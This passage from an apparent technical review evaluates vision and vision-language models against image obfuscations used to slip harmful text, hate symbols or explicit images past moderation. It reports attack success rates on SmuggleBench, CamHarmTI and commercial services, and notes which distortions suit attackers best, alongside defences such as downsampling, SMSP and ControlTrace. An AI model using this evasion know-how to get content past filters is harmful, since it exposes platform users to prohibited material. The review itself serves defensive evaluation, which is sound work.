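where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. So LAION-C is less like a typical web picture, but the FID says little about rare ones. If one LAION-400M picture in 1,000 were a photo mosaic, a model would have seen 400,000 of them, yet they would barely affect the collection's mean. Li and colleagues also don't give the distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, which would show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions.

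The results of fine-tuning a large vision transformer on LAION-C may provide better evidence of novelty than any of these. On Vertical Lines at full strength, the model's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images still contained most of the information, so the model had probably failed at first because it had never learned to classify such images. On Mosaic at full strength, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so lost information may explain much of the difficulty.

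Averaged over all strengths, accuracy after training was 93.6% on Vertical Lines, 96.8% on Glitched, 97.8% on Luminance Checkerboard and 89.8% on Geometric Shapes. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers need some caution because the paper's main results list accuracy before training as 64.4% and 24.6% respectively, but its breakdown by strength implies averages of about 12% and 45%.

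### The laboratory test with people

Li and colleagues recruited 20 university students with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness, and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each student sat in a darkened cabin with their chin on a rest, so everyone viewed the screen from the same distance. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons.

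The students practised on 45 clean pictures and 45 with distortions that didn't appear in the real test. Each then classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They earned 12 euros an hour, plus a small bonus for each block of 60 pictures in which their accuracy passed a set level. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so only about six students saw any one distortion.

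The researchers tested 58 vision models and published detailed results for 16 of them. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024, on 48,000 of the pictures. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. For each distortion, it includes the best of the 16 vision models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
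|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

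On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person and the best model have similar scores. Each person saw 300 pictures, which gives their score a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so these differences could be chance. On the other three distortions, the best models score far higher than the best person. The overall figure of 55.2% for the best person is the average of the highest human score on each distortion, since nobody saw all six.

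The best vision model overall belongs to the EVA family, whose training includes filling in hidden parts of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with partly covered objects. Results from BEiT models, which learn in a similar way, only partly support this. The larger one scored 43.8% on Stickers, the second-best result, but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. Older networks did badly on almost every distortion. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, less than half the average person's score.

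The researchers think some models recognise heavily covered objects from what remains of the background. If a little water is visible between the stickers, for example, "boat" is a sensible guess. Guessing from the background works in a test with 16 categories of ordinary photographs, but a content filter that relied on it could miss a prohibited object in an unusual setting.

The students also had a time limit of 2.5 seconds, whereas someone who comes across an obfuscated picture on a platform can enlarge it and study it for as long as they like. The students' scores therefore probably underestimate what an obfuscator's audience could recognise.

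### Do models still lag behind people?

In 2023, Stimberg and colleagues wrote that classifiers "significantly lag behind" human vision on degraded pictures. Two years later, Li and colleagues reported that people used to outperform models, but that the best models now match or outperform people. Models improved in between, but the two groups also used different pictures. Stimberg and colleagues kept only settings at which people could classify nearly every picture, while the average student recognised fewer than half of Li and colleagues' pictures. A model can beat people on pictures that people can't recognise and still fail on obfuscations, which are pictures that people still recognise easily.

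People still do better than models in other experiments. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), 50 people recognised objects from fragments of their outlines with high accuracy, while most of the more than 1,000 models tested did barely better than chance. Only models trained on about 5 billion pictures came close to human accuracy.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on distortions ranked by how much they lowered human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The score for a distortion at a given strength is then

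(mean on distorted pictures − mean on undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation on undistorted pictures).

A strongly negative score means that people found the distortion very hard. Researchers can use the ranking to exclude pictures on which people are merely guessing. Among the pictures that were hard but still readable, people often beat the models on those with strong blur. Web-trained models have certainly seen blur, so exposure to a distortion doesn't guarantee that a model will match people on it.

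### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%.

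| Mistakes in common, out of 20 each | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Li and colleagues report values between 0 and 0.4 for models compared with people, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. Near the top of this range, the person and the model in the example share about half of their mistakes. The person still recognises 10 pictures that the model gets wrong, and these are the kind that someone trying to get past a filter wants. The model also recognises 10 pictures that the person misses, but that doesn't help the platform catch the first 10.

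κ takes no account of which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a chair, they still agree.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. Part of the difference may come from accuracy alone. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out that κ can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. On Luminance Checkerboard, for instance, the average person scored 53.1% and the best model 98.6%. Even if that model failed only on pictures the person also missed, κ would be about 0.03. For the overall scores of 47.0% and 67.5%, the upper limit is about 0.6, so unequal accuracy can't fully explain values of 0.4 or less.

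A humanlike value on LAION-C is also hard to determine, because each picture in the experiment received only one human answer and Li and colleagues couldn't measure how consistent people are with each other. Xu and colleagues had several answers per picture for their distortions, and no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

The values are noisy too, and Li and colleagues reported no confidence intervals for them. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, even 400 trials left an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide. They also reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with people and confirmed that people agree more with each other than with models, but they couldn't reliably separate models ranked close together.

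Researchers can train models to make more humanlike mistakes, but so far the effect is small. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained some models on the correct labels of distorted pictures and others on people's answers. In a separate experiment with new pictures, the models trained on human answers matched a person's specific wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often.

### What carries over to obfuscations

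Li and colleagues chose the distortions in LAION-C to be unfamiliar, not to imitate attackers, but some resemble known obfuscations. Stickers and Geometric Shapes cover a picture much as overlays do, and Luminance Checkerboard changes brightness in patches, a little like LowContrastTriangles. LAION-C is most useful for showing how a model performs on a visible change that its developers didn't anticipate. Platforms face the same problem when people switch to a new obfuscation.

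A model's ImageNet-C score is an imperfect guide to its LAION-C score. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. In a random pair of these models, the one with the better ImageNet-C score would do worse on LAION-C about one time in six.

The accuracy figures carry over less well to adversarial obfuscation, because LAION-C averages over distortions and strengths, while an attacker can choose among them. One CLIP-trained vision transformer scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard but only 22.4% on Stickers. Stickers would still be a poor choice for most attackers, since the average person recognised only 29.1% of those pictures. A distortion is more useful to an attacker if people can still recognise the picture and the model can't. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 46.2% of the Glitched pictures, while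 the average person recognised 71.0%.

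## How vision-language models handle hidden text and figures

LAION-C tests whether a vision-language model can name the main object in a distorted picture. With a hidden-content image, the model may describe an ordinary scene, such as a forest, perfectly and still miss a word formed by the light and dark areas among the trees. People can read the word if they squint or step back. To moderate the picture, a model has to notice the word, read it, and judge whether it breaks the rules. A failure at any of these steps lets the picture through, so a benchmark that records only the final verdict can't show which step failed.

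### SmuggleBench

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, built SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images that contain harmful text. ("MLLM" is another term for a vision-language model.) They gathered about a million pictures from the web, grouped similar ones with software, and had experts reduce the groups to nine techniques. Six make the text hard to read, and the other three leave it readable but disguise its meaning, for example by surrounding it with a lot of other text. The researchers took 1,100 of the images from the web and generated the other 600, which contain either low-contrast text or "AI illusions", scenes whose parts form the text.

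An image stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators could read its text, so a model may be marked wrong on an image that one annotator couldn't read. In an appendix, the researchers also describe their low-contrast text as "imperceptible", which seems to conflict with this rule. Some of the models' failures in that category may be on text that people can hardly see either.

The prompt tells the model to transcribe any text in the picture and then to call the picture safe or unsafe. This gives two scores:

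attack success rate = images the model calls safe / all images

text extraction rate = images whose hidden characters all appear in the model's transcription / all images.

The formula for the text extraction rate checks which characters occur but not their order. The paper's placeholder phrase, "KILL ALL", uses only the letters A, I, K and L, so a transcription that read "alkali" would count as a success. If the scoring program follows the formula literally, it counts too many successes on pictures with a lot of text, where the right letters are likely to turn up by chance. But one missing character makes the whole image count as unread.

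The table covers OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, all released in 2025. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the text extraction rate.

| Technique | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.0% / 18.2% | 80.0% / 40.2% | 90.0% / 25.1% |
| Partly covered text | 98.9% / 9.7% | 82.9% / 22.7% | 89.5% / 19.6% |
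| Low contrast | 99.5% / 4.0% | 96.0% / 5.5% | 96.0% / 6.5% |
| Handwriting | 95.4% / 15.8% | 60.8% / 44.4% | 73.0% / 33.7% |
| Artistic lettering | 100.0% / 11.1% | 91.0% / 21.1% | 94.5% / 15.6% |
| AI illusions | 99.5% / 0.3% | 98.8% / 1.8% | 99.0% / 0.8% |
| Buried in other text | 98.0% / 42.3% | 84.0% / 62.6% | 86.0% / 58.6% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 99.0% / 58.0% | 87.0% / 72.0% | 94.0% / 69.0% |
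| Visual puzzles | 99.0% / 35.0% | 80.0% / 58.0% | 91.0% / 52.0% |
| Average of the nine | 98.6% / 21.6% | 84.5% / 36.5% | 90.4% / 31.1% |

Three smaller versions of Qwen3-VL passed between 87.7% and 91.9% of the images as safe, so the largest version had no clear advantage.

On the AI illusions, the models almost never transcribed the text, so they failed at reading it, before they could judge whether it was safe. On the everyday objects, GPT-5 often read the text and still passed the image. It transcribed the text in 58% of these images and passed 99% as safe, so it did both for at least 57% of them (58 + 99 − 100).

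On average, GPT-5 flagged only 1.4% of the images. Even if it had transcribed the text in every image it flagged, it would still have failed to flag about 94% of the images whose text it transcribed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding minimum is about 57%.

Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that harmless surroundings mislead the models, and that the models have seen too few such disguises in training. That may be right, but they don't report testing whether GPT-5 would also judge the same words safe in plain black type. Without that control, a "safe" verdict could mean that the model didn't see the text, misunderstood it in context, or wouldn't object to it anywhere.

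They also ran 28 models on a tenth of the benchmark, and none flagged even a fifth of the images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, had the lowest attack success rates, at 82.4% and 83.2%. The rate for GPT-4o, from 2024, was 98.4%. The reported percentages imply that the smallest category in this sample had only seven images, so differences of a few points mean little.

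### The same words in plain form

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a plain-text control. Its benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts, each pairing a picture with harmless-looking text. The picture shows an incomplete sentence and hides the missing word in the scene. The visible part might read "You are a", with an insult hidden below it.

The benchmark hides words in three ways. Object-formed text spells the word with objects such as shells or leaves. Compositional text builds the letters from the layout of the whole scene, so a person's hair and body might form a "d". Luminance-modulated text darkens parts of the picture in the shape of the letters. The control images show the same words in black on a white background.

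They also accounted for differences in the models' standards by first giving each model the sentences as ordinary text. They kept a post only if the model classified the full sentence as a violation and the incomplete one as harmless. They therefore tested each model only on messages it would flag if it could read them.

The table shows how often six of the 12 models, and people who knew that there was a hidden word, identified it.

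| Reader | Plain text | Object-formed | Luminance-modulated | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 84.4% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 97.7% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) | 99.7% | 84.0% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 100.0% | 73.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 76.3% | 54.1% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
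| People told to look | – | 97.00% | 98.25% | 95.75% |

(The paper's abstract gives 2.10% for GPT-4o on compositional text. The detailed results give 0.3%, and 2.1% is the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

The words are the same throughout, so the drops in accuracy must come from how they are hidden. GPT-4o lost less than a tenth of its accuracy when objects spelled the word and nearly all of it when the scene's layout did. A word made of shells still has clearly outlined letters, while in compositional text most of the edges belong to people, furniture or trees. A viewer can see those letters only by looking at the picture as a whole.

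The control also shows that a model can read a harmful message and still call it safe. GPT-4o read every word in the plain pictures but called only 73.2% of those posts harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 68.0% harmful. Both had objected to all of these sentences as typed text, although under a different prompt. So models can judge a quarter or more of the harmful messages in a test safe even when nothing is hidden. SmuggleBench's attack success rates probably include some failures of this kind.

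A model can also flag a post as harmful without reading its hidden word. LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 2023, read 0.4% of the compositional words but called 38.9% of the posts harmful. Every post in the test was harmful, so such flags counted as correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless posts.

The human reading scores come from four people who each examined 300 posts and were told to look for hidden words. In a second study, closer to what happens on a platform, 114 people judged whether posts were harmful without knowing that the pictures might hide anything. They were right in about 64% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of hiding and the device. They did better on phones than on computers, perhaps because a small screen makes the overall pattern easier to see.

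This second study used only six posts, two of each type, so one unusually easy or hard picture could have shifted the results. On compositional text, people judged 64% to 71% of the posts correctly, compared with 6.3% for Grok 4. On object-formed text, people judged 68% to 70% correctly, compared with 80.9% for Grok 4, which was helped by a prompt that told it the picture contained text. These results therefore show no general human advantage over the best models on object-formed text when people don't know what to look for.

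### Other ways of hiding content

*Hateful Illusion* is a set of AI-generated scenes that contain hate speech or hate symbols. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) generated 1,860 pictures and found that 1,571 carried the message, clearly or faintly. Of those 1,571, 604 contain hate speech and 967 contain hate symbols.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) summarises results for six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs. The best classifier, Q16 from 2022, detected 20.9% of the hidden hate speech and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. None of the VLMs exceeded 10.2%, even with a prompt that warned them about illusions and asked them to reason step by step.

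This study also tested the classifiers on the messages without hiding them. Q16 caught 69.6% of the unhidden hate speech and 84.6% of the unhidden symbols, so hiding them made a large difference. But four of the other classifiers caught fewer than half of the unhidden messages of either kind, so their near-zero scores on the illusions are weak evidence about the effect of hiding content.

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, which avoids the question of harm by using 112 generated scenes, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object, such as a cat. The researchers asked 11 models what each picture showed and whether it contained anything hidden. The models identified between 0% and 5.36% of the words or objects. Naming the right answer in a follow-up question barely helped, and OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, still didn't confirm a single hidden word or object. Since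 the models mostly failed even when told what to look for, their problem is with seeing the hidden content rather than guessing what the question is about.

IlluChar, the test set in *SMSP*, contains the same letters, digits and Chinese characters on a plain white background and hidden in either realistic scenes or simple textures such as stripes or noise. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, read 89.1% of the plain images, 9.3% of those with textures and 3.3% of those with realistic scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, read 87.5% of the plain images, 1.2% of those with textures and 3.5% of those with realistic scenes. Ten people read at least 99% of both kinds of hidden image.

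The effect is much smaller when the text stays in plain view and only the characters look unusual. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Chinese messages with characters split into their components or partly replaced with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. The models received the messages as typed text, and ten also received them as images. To check readability, two annotators tried to recover the original character from each of 572 altered forms and succeeded 99.13% of the time.

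Across 176,916 comparisons between an altered message and its original, the alterations lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on a task with four labels, two for harmful messages and two for other messages. The share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other messages that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Changing the words that made a message harmful lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, changing only the surrounding words lowered it by 2.1, and changing both lowered it by 8.5.

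The 5.0-point drop in accuracy understates how often the models' decisions changed. Only 75.7% of their correct decisions on the originals stayed correct after the alteration. On a smaller, more carefully balanced set of messages, the models labelled about 65% of the originals correctly. If that also holds for the full set, about 16% of all decisions went from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its answer when given the same message twice, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

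To find out where the models went wrong, they also asked each one for the text it read, the original message it recovered, and its verdict. The first error was in reading the text for 17% to 34% of responses, in recovering the original message for 10% to 15%, and in the verdict for 27% to 39%, depending on how strictly they compared the texts. More accurate reading alone therefore wouldn't be enough for this kind of obfuscation.

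Of these tests, SinoGlyphBench includes the newest models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all from 2026. The newest models tested on text hidden in scenes are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of 2025. Models released in late 2026 may therefore not show the same near-total failures.

### Why models miss large hidden shapes

On IlluChar's textured backgrounds, most models read small characters better than large ones. GLM-4.5V, a Chinese model from 2025, read 75.7% of the small characters, 26.3% of the medium ones and 1.3% of the large ones. It read 93.1% of the large ones on a white background, so their size alone wasn't the problem.

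A likely reason is that the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns the picture into numerical codes, usually works on small patches. A small hidden letter may fit into a few patches, while a large one spreads over many, each of which shows only leaves or stripes by itself.

The researchers describe the difference in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Leaves and stripes are high-frequency detail, while a large hidden letter is mostly low-frequency. In a CLIP encoder, the researchers measured what share of the most-attended parts of the image fell in the area of the characters. Nearly all did on plain images, but only 59.6% did on hidden-content images. When the researchers removed high frequencies and left the low ones unchanged, the share rose to 73.7%. This supports their explanation better than the attention maps alone would, because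 they changed only the suspected cause.

Two other results point to the vision encoder. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B was hardly better at compositional text than the version with a tenth as many parameters (0.6% against 0.5%). The two versions have similar vision encoders, and most of the extra parameters are in the language model. They also retrained different parts of the smaller version's encoder separately, and found that retraining only the early layers worked almost as well as retraining the whole encoder.

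In a related explanation, Li, Cai and Wang propose that large pictures produce many nearly identical codes that obscure the hidden content. They counted about 1,000 repeated codes for full-size pictures and about 10 after shrinking them. But a small picture produces far fewer codes, so this count would fall even if repetition did not contribute to the failures.

### Shrinking and smoothing the picture

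If fine detail is the problem, removing it should help, most simply by downsampling the picture (reducing it to fewer pixels). Li, Cai and Wang reduced the HC-Bench pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, and the 11 models then recognised between 91% and 100% of the hidden words and objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% to 100% for both words and objects.

These gains don't carry over to every model or picture. Chen and Soydaner repeated the test with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024. It recognised 17.0% of the hidden content at full size and only 2.7% after downsampling, probably because the tiny picture gave its encoder too little information. Downsampling also helped on CamHarmTI, but the researchers had partly selected the pictures for it, using a quality score that compared how well text-recognition software read each picture at full size and after shrinking.

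*SMSP* combines shrinking with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. A Fourier transform first splits the picture into components F(u, v), where u and v give the horizontal and vertical frequency. The filter then keeps the low ones:

F′(u, v) = F(u, v) if √(u² + v²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

A smaller r gives a blurrier picture. No single value suits every image, because the blur that reveals a large letter can erase a small one. So the method makes several versions of the image, with different amounts of blurring and shrinking, and gives them to the model together.

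With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) read 87.3% of the characters hidden in textures, up from 16.7%, and 77.2% of those hidden in scenes, up from 3.8%. A single fixed filter reached only 30.3% and 44.8%, respectively. Accuracy on the plain images also rose, from 93.2% to 97.3%.

### Learned views and recovered patterns

Chen and Soydaner let a model learn which version of a picture to trust. Their method, adaptive view retrieval, makes seven views of each picture, including the original, a smoothed one, one that emphasises edges, and three that separate a figure from its background. It makes the same seven views of every template in a library of known hateful words and symbols. CLIP turns all the views into numerical codes, and a small added network compares them. Apart from a constant factor, the score of template j for picture x is

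S(j, x) = Σ αₖ(x) × similarity(view k of x, view k of j), summed over the seven views.

The weights αₖ(x) add up to one and depend on the picture, so the method can rely on the smoothed view for one picture and on the figure-ground views for another. The template with the highest score is the method's prediction of the hidden message. A separate output classifies the picture as harmful or not.

On *Hateful Illusion*, this method with learned weights for each view reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, the average of its accuracy on hateful pictures (95.9%) and on harmless ones (90.6%). It reached 89.1% with equal weights for all views and 79.5% with only the original view. Most of the gain over the original view therefore came from using several views, and the rest from learning how to weight them.

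The method missed 41 hateful pictures in a test set of 1,170 and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. The harmless pictures all contained hidden digits, so the false-alarm rate of about 9% may not apply to ordinary photographs. The method also needs a template for each message, and Chen and Soydaner report that it did worse on families of symbols it hadn't been trained on, so it suits a platform that has a list of known symbols better than one where new slang appears every week.

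They also gave the seven views to Qwen2-VL-2B, one at a time, and report that it recognised 98.2% of the content in HC-Bench. But they counted a picture as correct if the model was right on any one view, and a platform doesn't know which of several conflicting answers is right.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, measured how much this matters. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) and hidden outlines of animals and objects, at least one of the seven views gave the right answer for 45.1% of the pictures. When the most common answer decided, accuracy was 19.4%. (They tested the views without the learned weights and had to choose some of the settings themselves.)

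Their own method, ControlTrace, tries to recover the hidden pattern directly. The people who make these pictures usually give an image generator a grey-scale pattern to follow while it paints the scene. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to work backwards from the finished picture to the pattern, using generated pictures for which they had kept the original. If c is the true pattern, ĝ the network's estimate and N the number of pixels, the main part of the training loss is

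L = (1/N) × Σ |ĝᵢ − cᵢ| + 1 − cos(ĝ, c).

The first term penalises wrong brightness at each pixel i. The cosine compares the two patterns as a whole and equals 1 when they differ at most in overall brightness. Two further terms train the network to get the edges right. A VLM then takes the recovered pattern as input instead of the scene.

The researchers compared the methods on FreqBlind, a set of 6,000 pictures with hidden outlines or four-letter words at three levels of visibility. The first two numeric columns give accuracy over all three levels. The last two come from tests that used only the faintest outlines and 10,000 ordinary photographs, with a prompt that allowed the answer "none".

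| Method | Outlines | Words | Faint outlines, "none" allowed | False reports on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 6.3% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Downsampling | 19.4% | 53.6% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| *SMSP* | 33.3% | 63.4% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Seven views, most common answer | 19.4% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| ControlTrace | 60.2% | 61.6% | 36.3% | 5.3% |

ControlTrace is much better than the others at outlines but about equal to *SMSP* on words. It is also fast, adding 7.4 milliseconds to the 138.6 that the model needs for the original picture. All the methods do poorly in the last two columns. At the faintest level, *SMSP* recognised 12.7% of the outlines and ControlTrace 45.4% when the model had to name something. Both did worse when it could answer "none".

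At a false-report rate of 5.3%, ControlTrace would wrongly report hidden content in about 530 of every 10,000 ordinary photographs. A false report would cause a false alarm only if it described something a platform would block, so a report of a hidden cat would not. The platform would therefore need a reliable way to judge what the reports describe.

The recovery network's performance also depends on how the picture was generated. With a different pattern-control component in the generator, ControlTrace recognised only 4.8% of the outlines, compared with 22.6% for *SMSP*. The network is also vulnerable to the small-norm perturbations used in older research. Changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, tailored to the network, lowered its accuracy on faint outlines from 43.3% to 9.0%.

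The experiments also suggest that a VLM's language model often completes a familiar hidden word from a few clear letters. When Liu and colleagues scrambled the letters of real words, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 points, depending on the method. The new letter order may have made some words harder to read, but the drop seems too large for that to be the only cause. Completing words this way would work less well for coded spellings and new slang.

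### Fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting

Li, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the vision encoder of two models, using 500 CamHarmTI posts of each type. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 89.3% of the compositional words, up from 0.5%, and 76.4% of the luminance-modulated ones, up from 4.9%. Its general ability, measured on a separate set of questions about pictures, stayed about the same. The encoder could evidently learn to pick out the hidden words, but the training and test posts hide them in the same three ways, so the result doesn't show that the model could read text hidden in a fourth way.

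Li, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on half of SmuggleBench and an equal number of safe pictures, this time changing all its parameters. The attack success rate on the other half fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the text extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. The fine-tuned model flagged about 85% of the AI illusions but transcribed the text in only 9% of them. The researchers infer that it mostly learned to recognise the style of these pictures.

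False alarms on safe pictures rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. At those rates, the model would wrongly flag 82,000 of a million harmless posts instead of 16,000. The safe pictures came from the open web, so few of them are likely to contain hidden text. A model that reacts to the style of hidden-text images would probably also flag a landscape that spells out a birthday greeting. This test wouldn't reveal that problem, but testing the model on hidden harmless words, as Chen and Soydaner did with digits, would reveal it.

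Step-by-step prompting has smaller benefits and drawbacks. Li, Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-235B to describe any strange textures, transcribe all the text and look for hidden meanings before deciding. The success rate of attacks against it fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while false alarms rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. It still passed 99.0% of the AI illusions. In *SMSP*, step-by-step prompting changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by less than one point; longer reasoning doesn't help a model that hasn't perceived the hidden content.

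Warnings work a little better when the text is visible. On SinoGlyphBench, telling the models to expect altered characters raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the alteration by 1.0 to 1.5 points, for both typed text and images.

Showing a model a few solved examples didn't help on HC-Bench, and Li, Zhou and colleagues report the same for CamHarmTI. However, for two of their three models, all the results with and without examples are identical to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be chance, so the examples may never have reached those models, or the table may contain a copying error.

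## How commercial image-moderation services respond to simple changes

A platform that doesn't want to train or prompt its own model can send each image to a commercial moderation service. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested three of these: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They applied seven generic changes to images from three collections and sent the services about 600,000 queries. None of the changes required knowing how a service works.

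Three of the changes have one fixed form: removing the colour, turning the picture into a colour negative, and swapping its colour channels, so that red areas might turn blue. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, vary in strength. Blur and noise usually count as common corruptions, but they count as obfuscations when someone adds them to get a picture past a filter.

The services report their results differently. OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. Amazon's returns labels such as "Explicit Nudity", each with a confidence score. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, its service separately rates how likely a picture is to contain adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content. To compare the three, Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as flagged if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated at least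 one category "likely" or "very likely".

These cut-offs affect the results. The *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* explain that a lower confidence threshold finds more prohibited content but also flags more harmless pictures. Some of the differences between services may therefore come from the cut-offs rather than the models.

### What the attack success rate counts

Alecci and colleagues define the attack success rate of a change T as

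ASR(T) = images flagged when clean but passed after T / images flagged when clean.

If a service flags 900 of 1,000 unaltered pictures and passes 90 of those 900 after a change, the rate is 10%. The 100 pictures it passed before the change don't count.

*Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) found that noise misled the general classifiers of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on nearly all of 100 cat pictures. However, the count included pictures that a service had mislabelled before any noise was added, 42 of them in Microsoft's case, so it does not separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

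The definition also avoids disputes about what is harmful, because Alecci and colleagues compared each service only with its own earlier decision. One of the three collections comes from *UnsafeBench*, for which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched for pictures with unsafe keywords and labelled each one safe or unsafe by hand. Their annotators agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.47, and a service may have a different policy from the annotators.

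However, the rate excludes harmful pictures that a service misses even when they are unaltered. Alecci and colleagues used the 3,010 pictures in UnsafeBench's sexual, violence and self-harm categories, and OpenAI's service flagged 704 of them before any alteration. Qu and colleagues had labelled 1,274 pictures in these categories unsafe. So even if every flag was correct, the service missed about 570 unaltered unsafe pictures, or 45%.

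Colour inversion then changed the service's decision on 34.66% of the 704 flagged pictures, leaving 460 still flagged. By the annotators' standard, the service now missed at least 64% of the 1,274 pictures, nearly twice the attack success rate, unless inversion also led it to flag pictures it had previously passed.

The rate also leaves out pictures that the service passed when clean but flagged after the change. Greyscale made the service pass 115 of the 704 pictures it had flagged when clean. If it also made the service flag 5% of the 2,306 pictures it had passed, that would add about 115 flags, and the total number of flags would stay about the same. That would suggest that the service is inconsistent near its cut-off rather than that greyscale hides harmful content. Qu and colleagues' own robustness test starts with every picture that a classifier had judged correctly, safe or unsafe,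 so its measure includes new false alarms.

### Results for the fixed changes

The table gives the number of clean pictures each service flagged, followed by the attack success rates. The pornographic pictures are a random sample from LSPD, a large research collection. Only OpenAI's service, which is free to use, was tested on the other two collections.

| | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, memes |
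|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when clean | 962 of 1,000 | 985 of 1,000 | 912 of 1,000 | 704 of 3,010 | 1,337 of 11,605 |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Amazon's service was unusually sensitive to colour inversion when classifying pornography. Greyscale and swapped channels changed few of its decisions, so missing or wrong colours can't fully explain the effect. Inversion also reverses light and dark, which may have caused the errors, but Alecci and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

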